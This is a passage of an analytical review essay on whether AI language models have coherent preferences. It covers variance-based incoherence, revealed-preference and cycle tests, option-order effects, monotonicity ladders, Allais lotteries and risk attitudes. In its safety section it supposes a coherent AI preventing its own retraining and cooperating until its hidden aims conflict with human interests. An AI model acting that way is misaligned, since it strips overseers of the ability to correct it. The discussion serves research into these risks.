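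This is weak evidence about AI. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and points out that people may understand intelligent creatures less well. For example, crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but have reasons that are harder for us to see.

Three years later he and his co-authors replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split their errors into two parts:

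Error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and a model whose errors cancel out on average scores 1. The abstract for the paper's poster on the ICLR conference website shortens the term to "incoherence", but this is a different quantity from the violation of axioms.

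A model that makes the shopper's circular choices in every run has no variance, but it violates transitivity. A model that thinks four exam answers are equally likely and picks one at random can be perfectly coherent, despite the variance in its answers across runs. Measuring error-incoherence also requires a correct answer, while applying the axioms of preference doesn't.

The experiments, from summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters). The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice safety questions. On all of them, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had markedly higher error-incoherence, though they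 were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This is good evidence that longer reasoning is associated with error-incoherence, but not that it causes it, since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

The results for scale were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that size did more to help the networks learn the right target than to help them approach it reliably.

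A rise in error-incoherence can be a side effect of improvement. Suppose a programming task has one test, and each attempt gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes in a share q of attempts, its mean squared error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by mean squared error, is therefore q, the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a model that passes 10% of the time. The relationship is looser with many tasks, because the measure adds up variance and error across tasks before dividing. But a model's error-incoherence will still rise if it goes from always failing a hard question to sometimes getting it right.

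*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that this definition makes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 extremely incoherent, and a rock extremely coherent. The definition does help predict whether repeated attempts will fix an error. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Larger reasoning budgets also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

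### Consequences for safety

Coherent systems are easier to predict. If a system prefers A to B and B to C, and its preferences are transitive, its developers can infer that it prefers A to C without testing that choice. They can learn its preferences from a limited number of choices, and may be able to correct them before deploying the system.

A coherent system with bad aims is more effective than an incoherent one because it doesn't undo its own work. AI Impacts compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, each of whom reverses the others' policies. Coherence could also make a system resist correction. A system that aims to maximise sales, and predicts that retraining would change that aim, has a reason to prevent the retraining. Most other aims would give it a similar reason. An agent with no preference about being retrained would lack that reason,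 so it matters for safety whether capable agents can keep incomplete preferences.

Incoherent systems are dangerous in other ways. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect failures on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that systematic errors would dominate if developers trained capable models on a badly specified objective, because such models would pursue it reliably.

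A system can become more powerful even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 40 while the coherent share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 20. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore proposes asking how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is.

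Coherence would still affect how much warning people get of a problem. Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, while a coherent system with subtly wrong aims might cooperate until those aims conflicted with human interests. He therefore suggests treating it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence start to rise together.

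## Whether models rank outcomes consistently

Decades before anyone tested a chatbot, economists worked out how to check whether a single ranking could explain all of a shopper's choices.

### Budgets and baskets

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit every week. In the first week, apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys two apples and four oranges. In the second week, apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and she buys four apples and two oranges. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so she could have bought it and had $2 left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of baskets explains both choices.

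Her choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. When a shopper buys one basket although she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much. GARP requires that if a chain of such choices leads from basket X to basket Y, she never buys Y when X is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with the quantity of goods explains them.

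Afriat also devised a score for how consistent a shopper's choices are. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The shopper in the example scores 0.8, because the contradiction in her choices disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of what she spent.

Yiting Chen and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). They asked it to divide budgets between pairs of options in four areas: risky investments, payments at different dates, gifts to another person, and food. Its choices were more consistent than those of human participants, though their consistency depended on how the researchers worded them.

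GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this result is mostly of historical interest. The test was also fairly easy, because a model that always spends half its budget on each good satisfies GARP at any prices, whatever the goods are.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They then used the following procedure:

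1. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter.
2. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities.
3. They swapped the two outcomes, asked again, and averaged over both orders to get the rate at which the model chose each outcome.
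4. They fitted a utility to every outcome, then used the fit to decide which pairs to ask about next. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they concentrated on pairs with similar utilities and on outcomes that they had compared less often.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity that varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If the utilities of x and y vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is

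P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76% of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 23 models, although an appendix lists 33. The models range from open ones with about a billion parameters or fewer to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of 2024. The paper mostly plots its trends against scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, so the trends are more directly about capability than scale, although the paper often describes them as effects of scale.

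Models with higher MMLU scores gave more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that preferences become more complete, but completeness doesn't require decisiveness. An agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences. Forcing models to choose also hides any pairs of outcomes they can't compare. Mazeika and colleagues concede that decisive answers could still form a random pattern, so they also counted cycles.

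They sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability that a model's choices among them were circular. This probability fell sharply as capability rose, to below 1% in the largest models. It would be 25% for a model that settled each pair by tossing a coin, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of choices are circular.

Part of this fall probably just reflects more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of cycles in sampled preferences, so it seems to include cycles caused by noise. If three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1, the means form a perfect ranking, but drawing one answer for each pair produces a cycle about 10% of the time. A model can therefore lower its cycle rate by applying the same ranking less noisily. But decisiveness alone can't bring the rate down to 1%, because a model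 that picked a winner for each pair at random and then stuck to it would be completely decisive and still have a cycle rate of 25%.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to predict choices left out of the fit, and the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Together with the low cycle rate, this is good evidence that something close to a single ranking explains the larger models' averaged answers.

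### What the ranking is a ranking of

A model that always picked the longer text would pass all of these tests. Its choices could never be circular, because if text A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Except when two texts were the same length, it would always have a preference, and it would give the same answer when the options were swapped or relabelled. The number of characters would serve as a utility function and predict new choices perfectly. A consistent ranking therefore does not by itself show that a model is ranking outcomes rather than the sentences that describe them.

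GPT-4o was clearly doing more than this. It chose "You receive a car" over "You receive $1,000", which is one character longer, and chose $10,000 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question and placed it after long software logs. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions.

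They also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical predictors, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. The probes predicted the models' choices more accurately in larger models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if text length determined the choices, a probe could presumably learn to predict length too.

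A rule such as "pick whichever text sounds nicer" would be much harder to exclude, because it would lead to the same choices after translation and mostly agree with sensible preferences. It would differ from them when a bad outcome had a pleasant description, so researchers could test for it by describing the same outcomes in warm and cold language.

### Forced choices and neutral answers

Mazeika and colleagues didn't let models say they had no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how much this affected their claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality.

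They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons, and every country received the same score.

This result weakens the claim that GPT-4o has strong views about nationality. The ranking may consist of faint leanings that appear only when the model has to break a tie. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4o's preferences are incoherent. If the model is indifferent between lives in different countries, its preferences among them are complete and transitive. Khan and colleagues tested the relative value of lives in one model and didn't repeat the cycle counts or the fit to all 500 outcomes.

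The neutral answers might also be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favouring one country's population when asked directly. Developers have good reason to train models to say that all lives are equal, and a model could learn to say so while still favouring some countries in its choices. A test could keep the neutral option but make the numbers unequal. A model that values all lives equally should save eleven people in one country over ten in another, whichever countries they are. If a model did so for some pairs of countries but stayed neutral for others, it would have a preference that its neutral answers didn't show.

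Khan and colleagues also found that formatting affected answers to opinion surveys. They tested GPT-4o and four other leading models of the time, changing only whether the answer options ran from high to low or low to high, and whether the model replied with a number or the full text. The models' answers often shifted by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

This seems to conflict with the strong correlations in *Utility Engineering*, but both findings can be true. Models rank an asteroid impact below a kayak whatever the question format, and a few hundred comparisons that easy will produce a high correlation. The format can still change their answers when two options are close, and survey questions about values include many more close calls than a list of outcomes as different as asteroid impacts and kayaks.

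### The order of the options

Models sometimes pick an option by its letter, regardless of the outcome it describes. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Averaging over both orders gives each option a 50% rate, which counts as indifference in the fitted model.

They give two reasons for this treatment. First, GPT-4o consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, so the letter affected its choice only for sums in between. Second, across many models, utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted new choices markedly better than those fitted without averaging. They conclude that models have learned to use "always pick A" to express indifference when they have no other way to do so.

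The better predictions show that averaging removes something irrelevant to the ranking, but it's less clear that the model is indifferent. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer the car to $2,900 and prefer $3,100 to the car. If it couldn't compare the two, an extra $100 would not make it prefer the money. The sums in the published example are too far apart to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

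The difference matters if someone deploys the model as a trader. Suppose GPT-4o also answers "A" in both orders when the sum is $2,500 or $4,000. A dealer who always lists his own offer first could sell the model the car for $4,000 and then buy it back for $2,500. The model would lose $1,500, but averaging would record it as indifferent in both trades. If it were truly indifferent both times, transitivity would require it to be indifferent between $4,000 and $2,500 too, and presumably it isn't.

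Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested what happens without averaging. They took short descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, from an earlier study and used its ratings to sort them into six levels of severity. At each level, they paired every kind with every other and asked the model which act was worse. One pair was a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers. They presented each level's 21 pairs in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model.

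The researchers tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly instead of sampling repeatedly. A set of outcomes passed if a single ranking agreed with the model's more probable answer on all 21 pairs.

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 passing, followed by DeepSeek with 9. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to give the answer that fits the ranking at least 90% probability on every pair. Six of those 8 were GPT-5.2's.

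Passing 36 sets out of 60 is far better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues interpret these results as weak and unstable structure. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 such questions fit a ranking, so a model that answered at random would pass about one set in 400.

The test is also strict, because each set contains 35 groups of three descriptions and a single cycle fails the whole set. If each group independently had a 1% chance of being circular, about 30% of sets would fail. So a model could have a cycle rate as low as the one Mazeika and colleagues report and still fail several of its 12 sets. GPT-5.2's two failures are consistent with a rate that low. It was probably the most capable of the five models in this mode, which fits the idea that capability makes models more consistent, but five models from five developers can't establish a trend.

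Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the answers could come from a mixture of rankings, as they would if a model played several characters who each ranked the wrongs consistently. A mixture would limit which combinations of probabilities are possible. For example, if 90% of the characters consider A worse than B, and 90% consider B worse than C, then at least 80% must consider A worse than C. Only 13 of the 60 sets satisfied all such limits. This is some evidence against the idea that models look inconsistent merely because they switch between consistent characters.

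The order of the options had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons (five models at six severity levels each), swapping the options changed the ranking, changed which choices were circular, or made a ranking appear or disappear. In one of Grok's sets, swapping moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. GPT-5.2's results were stable at three of the six severity levels.

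Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid most of this inconsistency. In the averages, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. None of the four matched the ranking in any of that model's individual sets. Gemini's average also fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did.

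Averaging over the order of the options can remove a cycle. Suppose that in one order a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, which forms a cycle. If swapping the options leaves the first two rates unchanged but lowers the third to 30%, the model chooses C over A only 45% of the time on average, so its majority choices rank A above B and B above C.

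This criticism applies only partly to *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues averaged over option order and repeated samples of the same pair. Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different descriptions of wrongdoing, and a model can reasonably rank a minor theft and a serious one differently. The averages in *Utility Engineering* may well reveal an underlying ranking, but a user who asks a question once gets an answer that also depends on which option came first.

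### Strengthening one option at a time

If a model prefers a kayak to a concert ticket, it should also prefer a better kayak to the same ticket. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) bases a large test on this idea, using outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each suitable outcome into a ladder of seven steps, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. People reviewed the ladders and selected 35 for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked all 146. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 picked the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, put all seven steps in the right order after a shuffle, and found no strong evidence that the steps differed in something other than the intended feature. One hundred ladders met all three conditions. The check on the intended feature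 was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it outright, and the researchers let through another 115 whose results were inconclusive.

The main experiment paired each step of each ladder with the same 30 comparison statements. A model made each choice 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one comparison statement. Strict monotonicity is the share of these curves that never fall as the steps improve.

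When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. This figure is high partly because the researchers had removed ladders that confused GPT-5.5. Strict monotonicity averaged only 59.5% across 16 model configurations, or 62.8% without the one base model. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent and that earlier claims of coherence may be too strong.

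Some falling curves reveal incoherence. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4 when it compares them directly, chooses step 4 over the concert ticket, but chooses the ticket over step 5, its preferences are circular. But if the rate at which it chooses the step over the ticket drops from 90% at step 4 to 80% at step 5, the model still prefers both steps to the ticket, and this doesn't violate transitivity. Strict monotonicity counts both kinds of fall as failures.

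The measure can also give a model too high a score, because a flat curve never falls. A model that always answered "A" would choose every step exactly half the time and score 100%.

### How much of the failure is noise

With 20 independent trials, chance alone would make many curves fall at some point. If a model had a true probability of 50% of choosing each of two steps over the comparison statement, the better step would win fewer trials than the worse one 44% of the time. With seven such steps, the curve would avoid falling in well under 1% of cases. Even if the better step raised the true rate from 50% to 60%, it would still win fewer trials about one time in five.

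But the trials were not independent. At a temperature of 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so ten copies of the same question will usually get the same answer. The 20 trials therefore amount to little more than one observation in each order, and most rates should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models mostly gave one answer, with rates near 0% or 100%. The calculation above therefore greatly overstates the sampling noise, at least for models that answer without reasoning. A reasoning model writes a long text first, which gives small numerical differences more chances to change the answer.

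But a temperature of 0 exaggerates small changes in near-ties. If an incidental change in wording lowers the probability of choosing the ladder's outcome from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer switches. The reversal is repeatable, but it may reflect only a very small change in the model's leaning.

Ajayi and colleagues respond to worries about their measure with several trend tests. In 77.2% of curves, there was a significant upward trend under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether a quantity tends to rise across ordered groups. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation on average. They also trained a statistical model to predict choices left out of its training data, and including the step improved its predictions for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and language model.

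These tests show that models respond to the quality of the options on the ladders, but not that the reversals are more than noise. A coherent agent that made occasional random errors would also produce strong upward trends with a few dips. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test also treats the 20 trials as independent, which exaggerates its significance when most of them are copies. The paper defines two checks that would address noise directly, one based on resampling and the other on confidence intervals, but reports no results from either.

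Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would be spread evenly across topics, whereas monotonicity was much lower for personal freedom than for life and species (38% against 68% with reasoning off). But if models are closer to indifferent on contested topics, I'd expect noise to be uneven too, because small disturbances more easily change an answer when a model is nearly indifferent. There are also few ladders per topic, with three on personal freedom, four on life and species, and only one on religion, which also scored low.

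### Reasoning, size and capability

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning both off and on. The table gives each model's strict monotonicity and the share of its curves that had a significant upward trend.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
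| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models, and by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family. The exception was GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, where strict monotonicity fell by almost nine percentage points.

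The share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six models. This suggests that reasoning flattened many curves, perhaps because a model that reasons first gives the same answer at every step. That can be coherent, since someone who would save a child's life rather than receive a kayak should also choose the child's life over a better kayak. But a flat curve passes whether or not the model would respond to the improvement in a closer choice, so some of the gain from reasoning may come from fewer choices being close.

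The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, against 79.5% for the post-trained model without reasoning. Post-training may well make choices more coherent, but this comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its token probabilities instead of its written answers. These probabilities are rarely equal, so almost no curve is flat and the slightest dip counts as a failure. The paper is also unclear about which way the base model's curves slope. An appendix describes a strong trend in the wrong direction, while the main results report a significant upward trend in 87.4% of the curves.

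Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini scored higher on monotonicity than the larger standard model, both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, the practice of training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may explain this. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than standard GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Yet Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the study, scored highest. With so few families and such different training, these scores don't show much of a relationship between monotonicity and capability.

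These findings only partly conflict with *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models to compare outcomes that have little in common, and more capable models ranked them with few cycles. Ajayi and colleagues changed one outcome slightly at a time, which tests whether a model's ranking stays consistent when the differences are small. A model could rank broad kinds of outcome stably and still be erratic about fine distinctions, as people often are. Ajayi and colleagues could measure how often these inconsistencies lead to circular preferences by reanalyzing their existing data, leaving out the flat curves and counting only the reversals that change which option the model usually chooses.

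## Whether choices under risk fit expected utility

A model can rank sure outcomes consistently and still choose between lotteries in ways that fit no utility function. People often do this with the lotteries Allais devised to challenge the independence axiom.

### The Allais choices

Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random. An agent chooses between lotteries A and B and then, separately, between C and D.

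| Lottery | Tickets 1 to 89 | Tickets 90 to 99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, because it guarantees $1 million while B carries a 1% chance of winning nothing. Many of them then choose D, because a 10% chance of winning is barely worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

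Independence forbids this combination. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to prefer either lottery in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Both choices therefore depend on the same difference in expected utility:

EU(A) − EU(B) = EU(C) − EU(D) = 0.11u($1m) − 0.10u($5m) − 0.01u($0).

If this difference is positive, the agent should choose A and C. If it is negative, the agent should choose B and D.

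Choosing A over B is consistent with expected utility on its own. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to $0, 1 to $1 million and only 1.05 to $5 million. Its expected utility is 1 from A and 0.995 from B, so it chooses A. It chooses C over D for the same reason, since C gives 0.11 and D gives 0.105. This agent is extremely risk averse, but its choices are coherent. To find a violation, researchers therefore have to give the same model both the choice between A and B and the choice between C and D.

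A language model's answers also vary from sample to sample. But the difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs, so if the noise depends only on that difference, a model that chooses A in 60% of samples should choose C in about 60% too. The same is true if the model plays a mixture of characters who each maximise expected utility, provided both questions bring out the same mixture. If a model chose A 80% of the time and C only 20% of the time, neither this kind of noise nor such a mixture would explain it.

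### Lotteries over the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues looked for departures from expected utility in general. They added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, to their list of outcomes and fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's forced choices. They then compared this utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's outcomes. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1.2 and $0 has −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.4, so a fitted utility of 0.1 would leave a gap of 0.3.

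The average gap was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend for implicit lotteries, whose probabilities the model has to infer. For example, a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 is in effect a lottery over the possible candidates. The correlation between MMLU scores and the gap for these lotteries was −0.68. This trend is harder to interpret because calculating the gap requires a probability for each outcome. If those probabilities differ from the model's own credences, even a coherent model will show a gap.

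This test is stricter than the axioms in one respect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between lotteries, but the fitted utilities reflect how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another. Suppose three outcomes have fitted utilities of 0, 1 and 4, and the model considers the middle one as good as a fifty-fifty lottery between the others. That preference is coherent, but it gives the lottery a fitted utility of 1, while the average utility of the lottery's two outcomes is 2. A large gap between the two figures is therefore weak evidence of incoherence, though a small gap is better evidence that the model treats probabilities sensibly.

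Some of the decline is probably due to noise, as with the cycle rates. If a weak model answers erratically, its fitted utilities will be imprecise, which is enough to create gaps.

A small average gap also wouldn't rule out Allais's pattern. Suppose an agent values $0 at 0, $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 1.1. It should then be indifferent in both of Allais's choices. If it overvalues A and D by 0.01 each, it will choose both and violate independence, but a gap that small would disappear in an average over many lotteries.

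### Valuing a step for where it leads

An agent that maximises expected utility should also value a situation according to its possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, the agent should value hard work at 7 and coasting at 2, ignoring the effort involved.

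Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each a Markov process with two starting states, two final states and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They estimated each model's utilities for all four states, then looked for the values of the final states that best explained those utilities. These values explained the utilities better in larger models.

As a check, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The fit became much worse, so the method's flexibility alone doesn't explain the original result. But that result doesn't establish that models value hard work as a means to promotion. People write approvingly of both hard work and promotion, and a model that had absorbed this approval without connecting the two would also rate hard work above coasting.

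### Reasoning and probability weights

Tak and colleagues tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more directly. Some questions gave the model a clear goal. Others left room for its own preferences, and for these they checked only whether its answers were consistent. They scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models of different families and sizes scored higher with reasoning on, and they conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements.

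Questions that state a goal partly test whether a model can work out how to achieve it, so some of the improvement may be in problem solving. A combined score also can't show whether reasoning helps with independence as much as with transitivity.

They then examined how one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, handles probabilities. They offered it a sure sum or a gamble that pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing. They assumed that the model values the gamble at w(p)u(G), where w(p) is the weight it gives to the probability and u(x) = x^ρ. Expected utility allows any value of ρ above zero, so the agent can be as cautious as it likes, but it requires w(p) = p. To estimate the weights, Tak and colleagues used a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec:

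w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α].

When α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.07 and a 99% chance about 0.95. Raising a probability from 99% to 100% therefore adds five times as much weight as it should, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds slightly less than it should. This is one explanation for why people choose both A and D.

Qwen3-4B's estimated weights were close to the true probabilities, and ρ was close to 1. The model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. The simplest explanation is that it calculated the average payout and chose the larger amount.

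Gambles with a single prize are a limited test, however. An agent that has a square-root utility function and weights probabilities accurately values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, and so does an agent that values money linearly but squares every probability. The two agree about every single-prize gamble and can disagree only about lotteries with several prizes, such as Allais's lottery B. Only the first agent is guaranteed to satisfy independence in those lotteries.

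Qwen3-4B's attitude to risk was also easy to change. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payout. Prompting it to act angry made it accept more gambles, including some with a lower average payout than the sure sum. These emotional prompts slightly reduced its compliance with the axioms. Its choices were fairly coherent under each prompt, but a user who switched prompts between trades could probably exploit it.

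### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, deliberately kept twelve models from reasoning before they chose between financial assets. Each model saw menus of assets and had to pick one from each menu by writing a single token. The menus described each asset by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. A typical menu offered one asset with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%.

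They used six diagnostics:

- Completeness: the model answers with one of the labels on the menu.
- Reflexivity: two labels for the same asset get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: the model prefers an asset with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity: its choices don't form cycles.
- Continuity: its choice probabilities change gradually as return and risk change.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third asset leaves the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged.

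Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity held perfectly or nearly so. Reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives were the weakest throughout. Moving an asset to another position on the menu could change the value the model gave it, and adding a third asset that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. The order of preference was fairly stable, so these effects mostly changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent.

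The completeness diagnostic is weaker than the axiom of that name, because a model can pass it without being able to compare the assets.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also a different requirement from the independence axiom, despite the similar name. It requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options are added or removed, whereas the axiom concerns mixing two lotteries with a third. Suppose a model chooses asset A over asset B with odds of four to one (80% to 20%). If adding a useless asset C changes those odds to nine to one, the model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though it still prefers A and the choice involves no mixing of lotteries.

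Such a violation isn't always irrational. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. If the company adds an identical blue bus, she will presumably still drive half the time and split her bus trips evenly between the two colours. The odds of car to red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which seems sensible. It's harder to justify a model's preference changing because of an asset it would never choose.

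The mathematics of a language model guarantees this property only within a single prompt. If the model gives the labels A and B scores of s(A) and s(B), the odds of choosing A over B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp[(s(A) − s(B)) / τ],

where τ is the temperature. The score of C doesn't appear in this formula. But a model can only consider C if the prompt mentions it, and changing the prompt can change the scores of A and B.

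An agent can pass all six diagnostics and still violate the independence axiom. Suppose it ranks assets by their expected return minus their standard deviation. A 10% chance of $100 has an expected return of $10 and a standard deviation of $30, so it scores −20. Having nothing scores 0, so the agent would refuse the 10% chance even if it were free. But the agent prefers $100 for certain to nothing, so independence requires it to prefer a 10% chance of $100 to nothing as well.

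Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion by assuming a quadratic utility function, so those estimates don't test whether the model maximises expected utility. All twelve models were risk averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have specified levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Developers can therefore choose a model's attitude to risk, at least for choices like these.

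### The move towards expected value

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and found much less risk aversion. Their main comparison covers nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In the basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They repeated each offer 50 times and estimated the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it is equally likely to choose either option.

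A model that maximises the expected number of tokens takes any sure amount above 10 and gambles when the sure amount is lower. If it also takes a sure 10, its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this estimate rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Answers also became less sensitive to the format of the question. Reasoning modes were off in this comparison, so they can't explain the trend.

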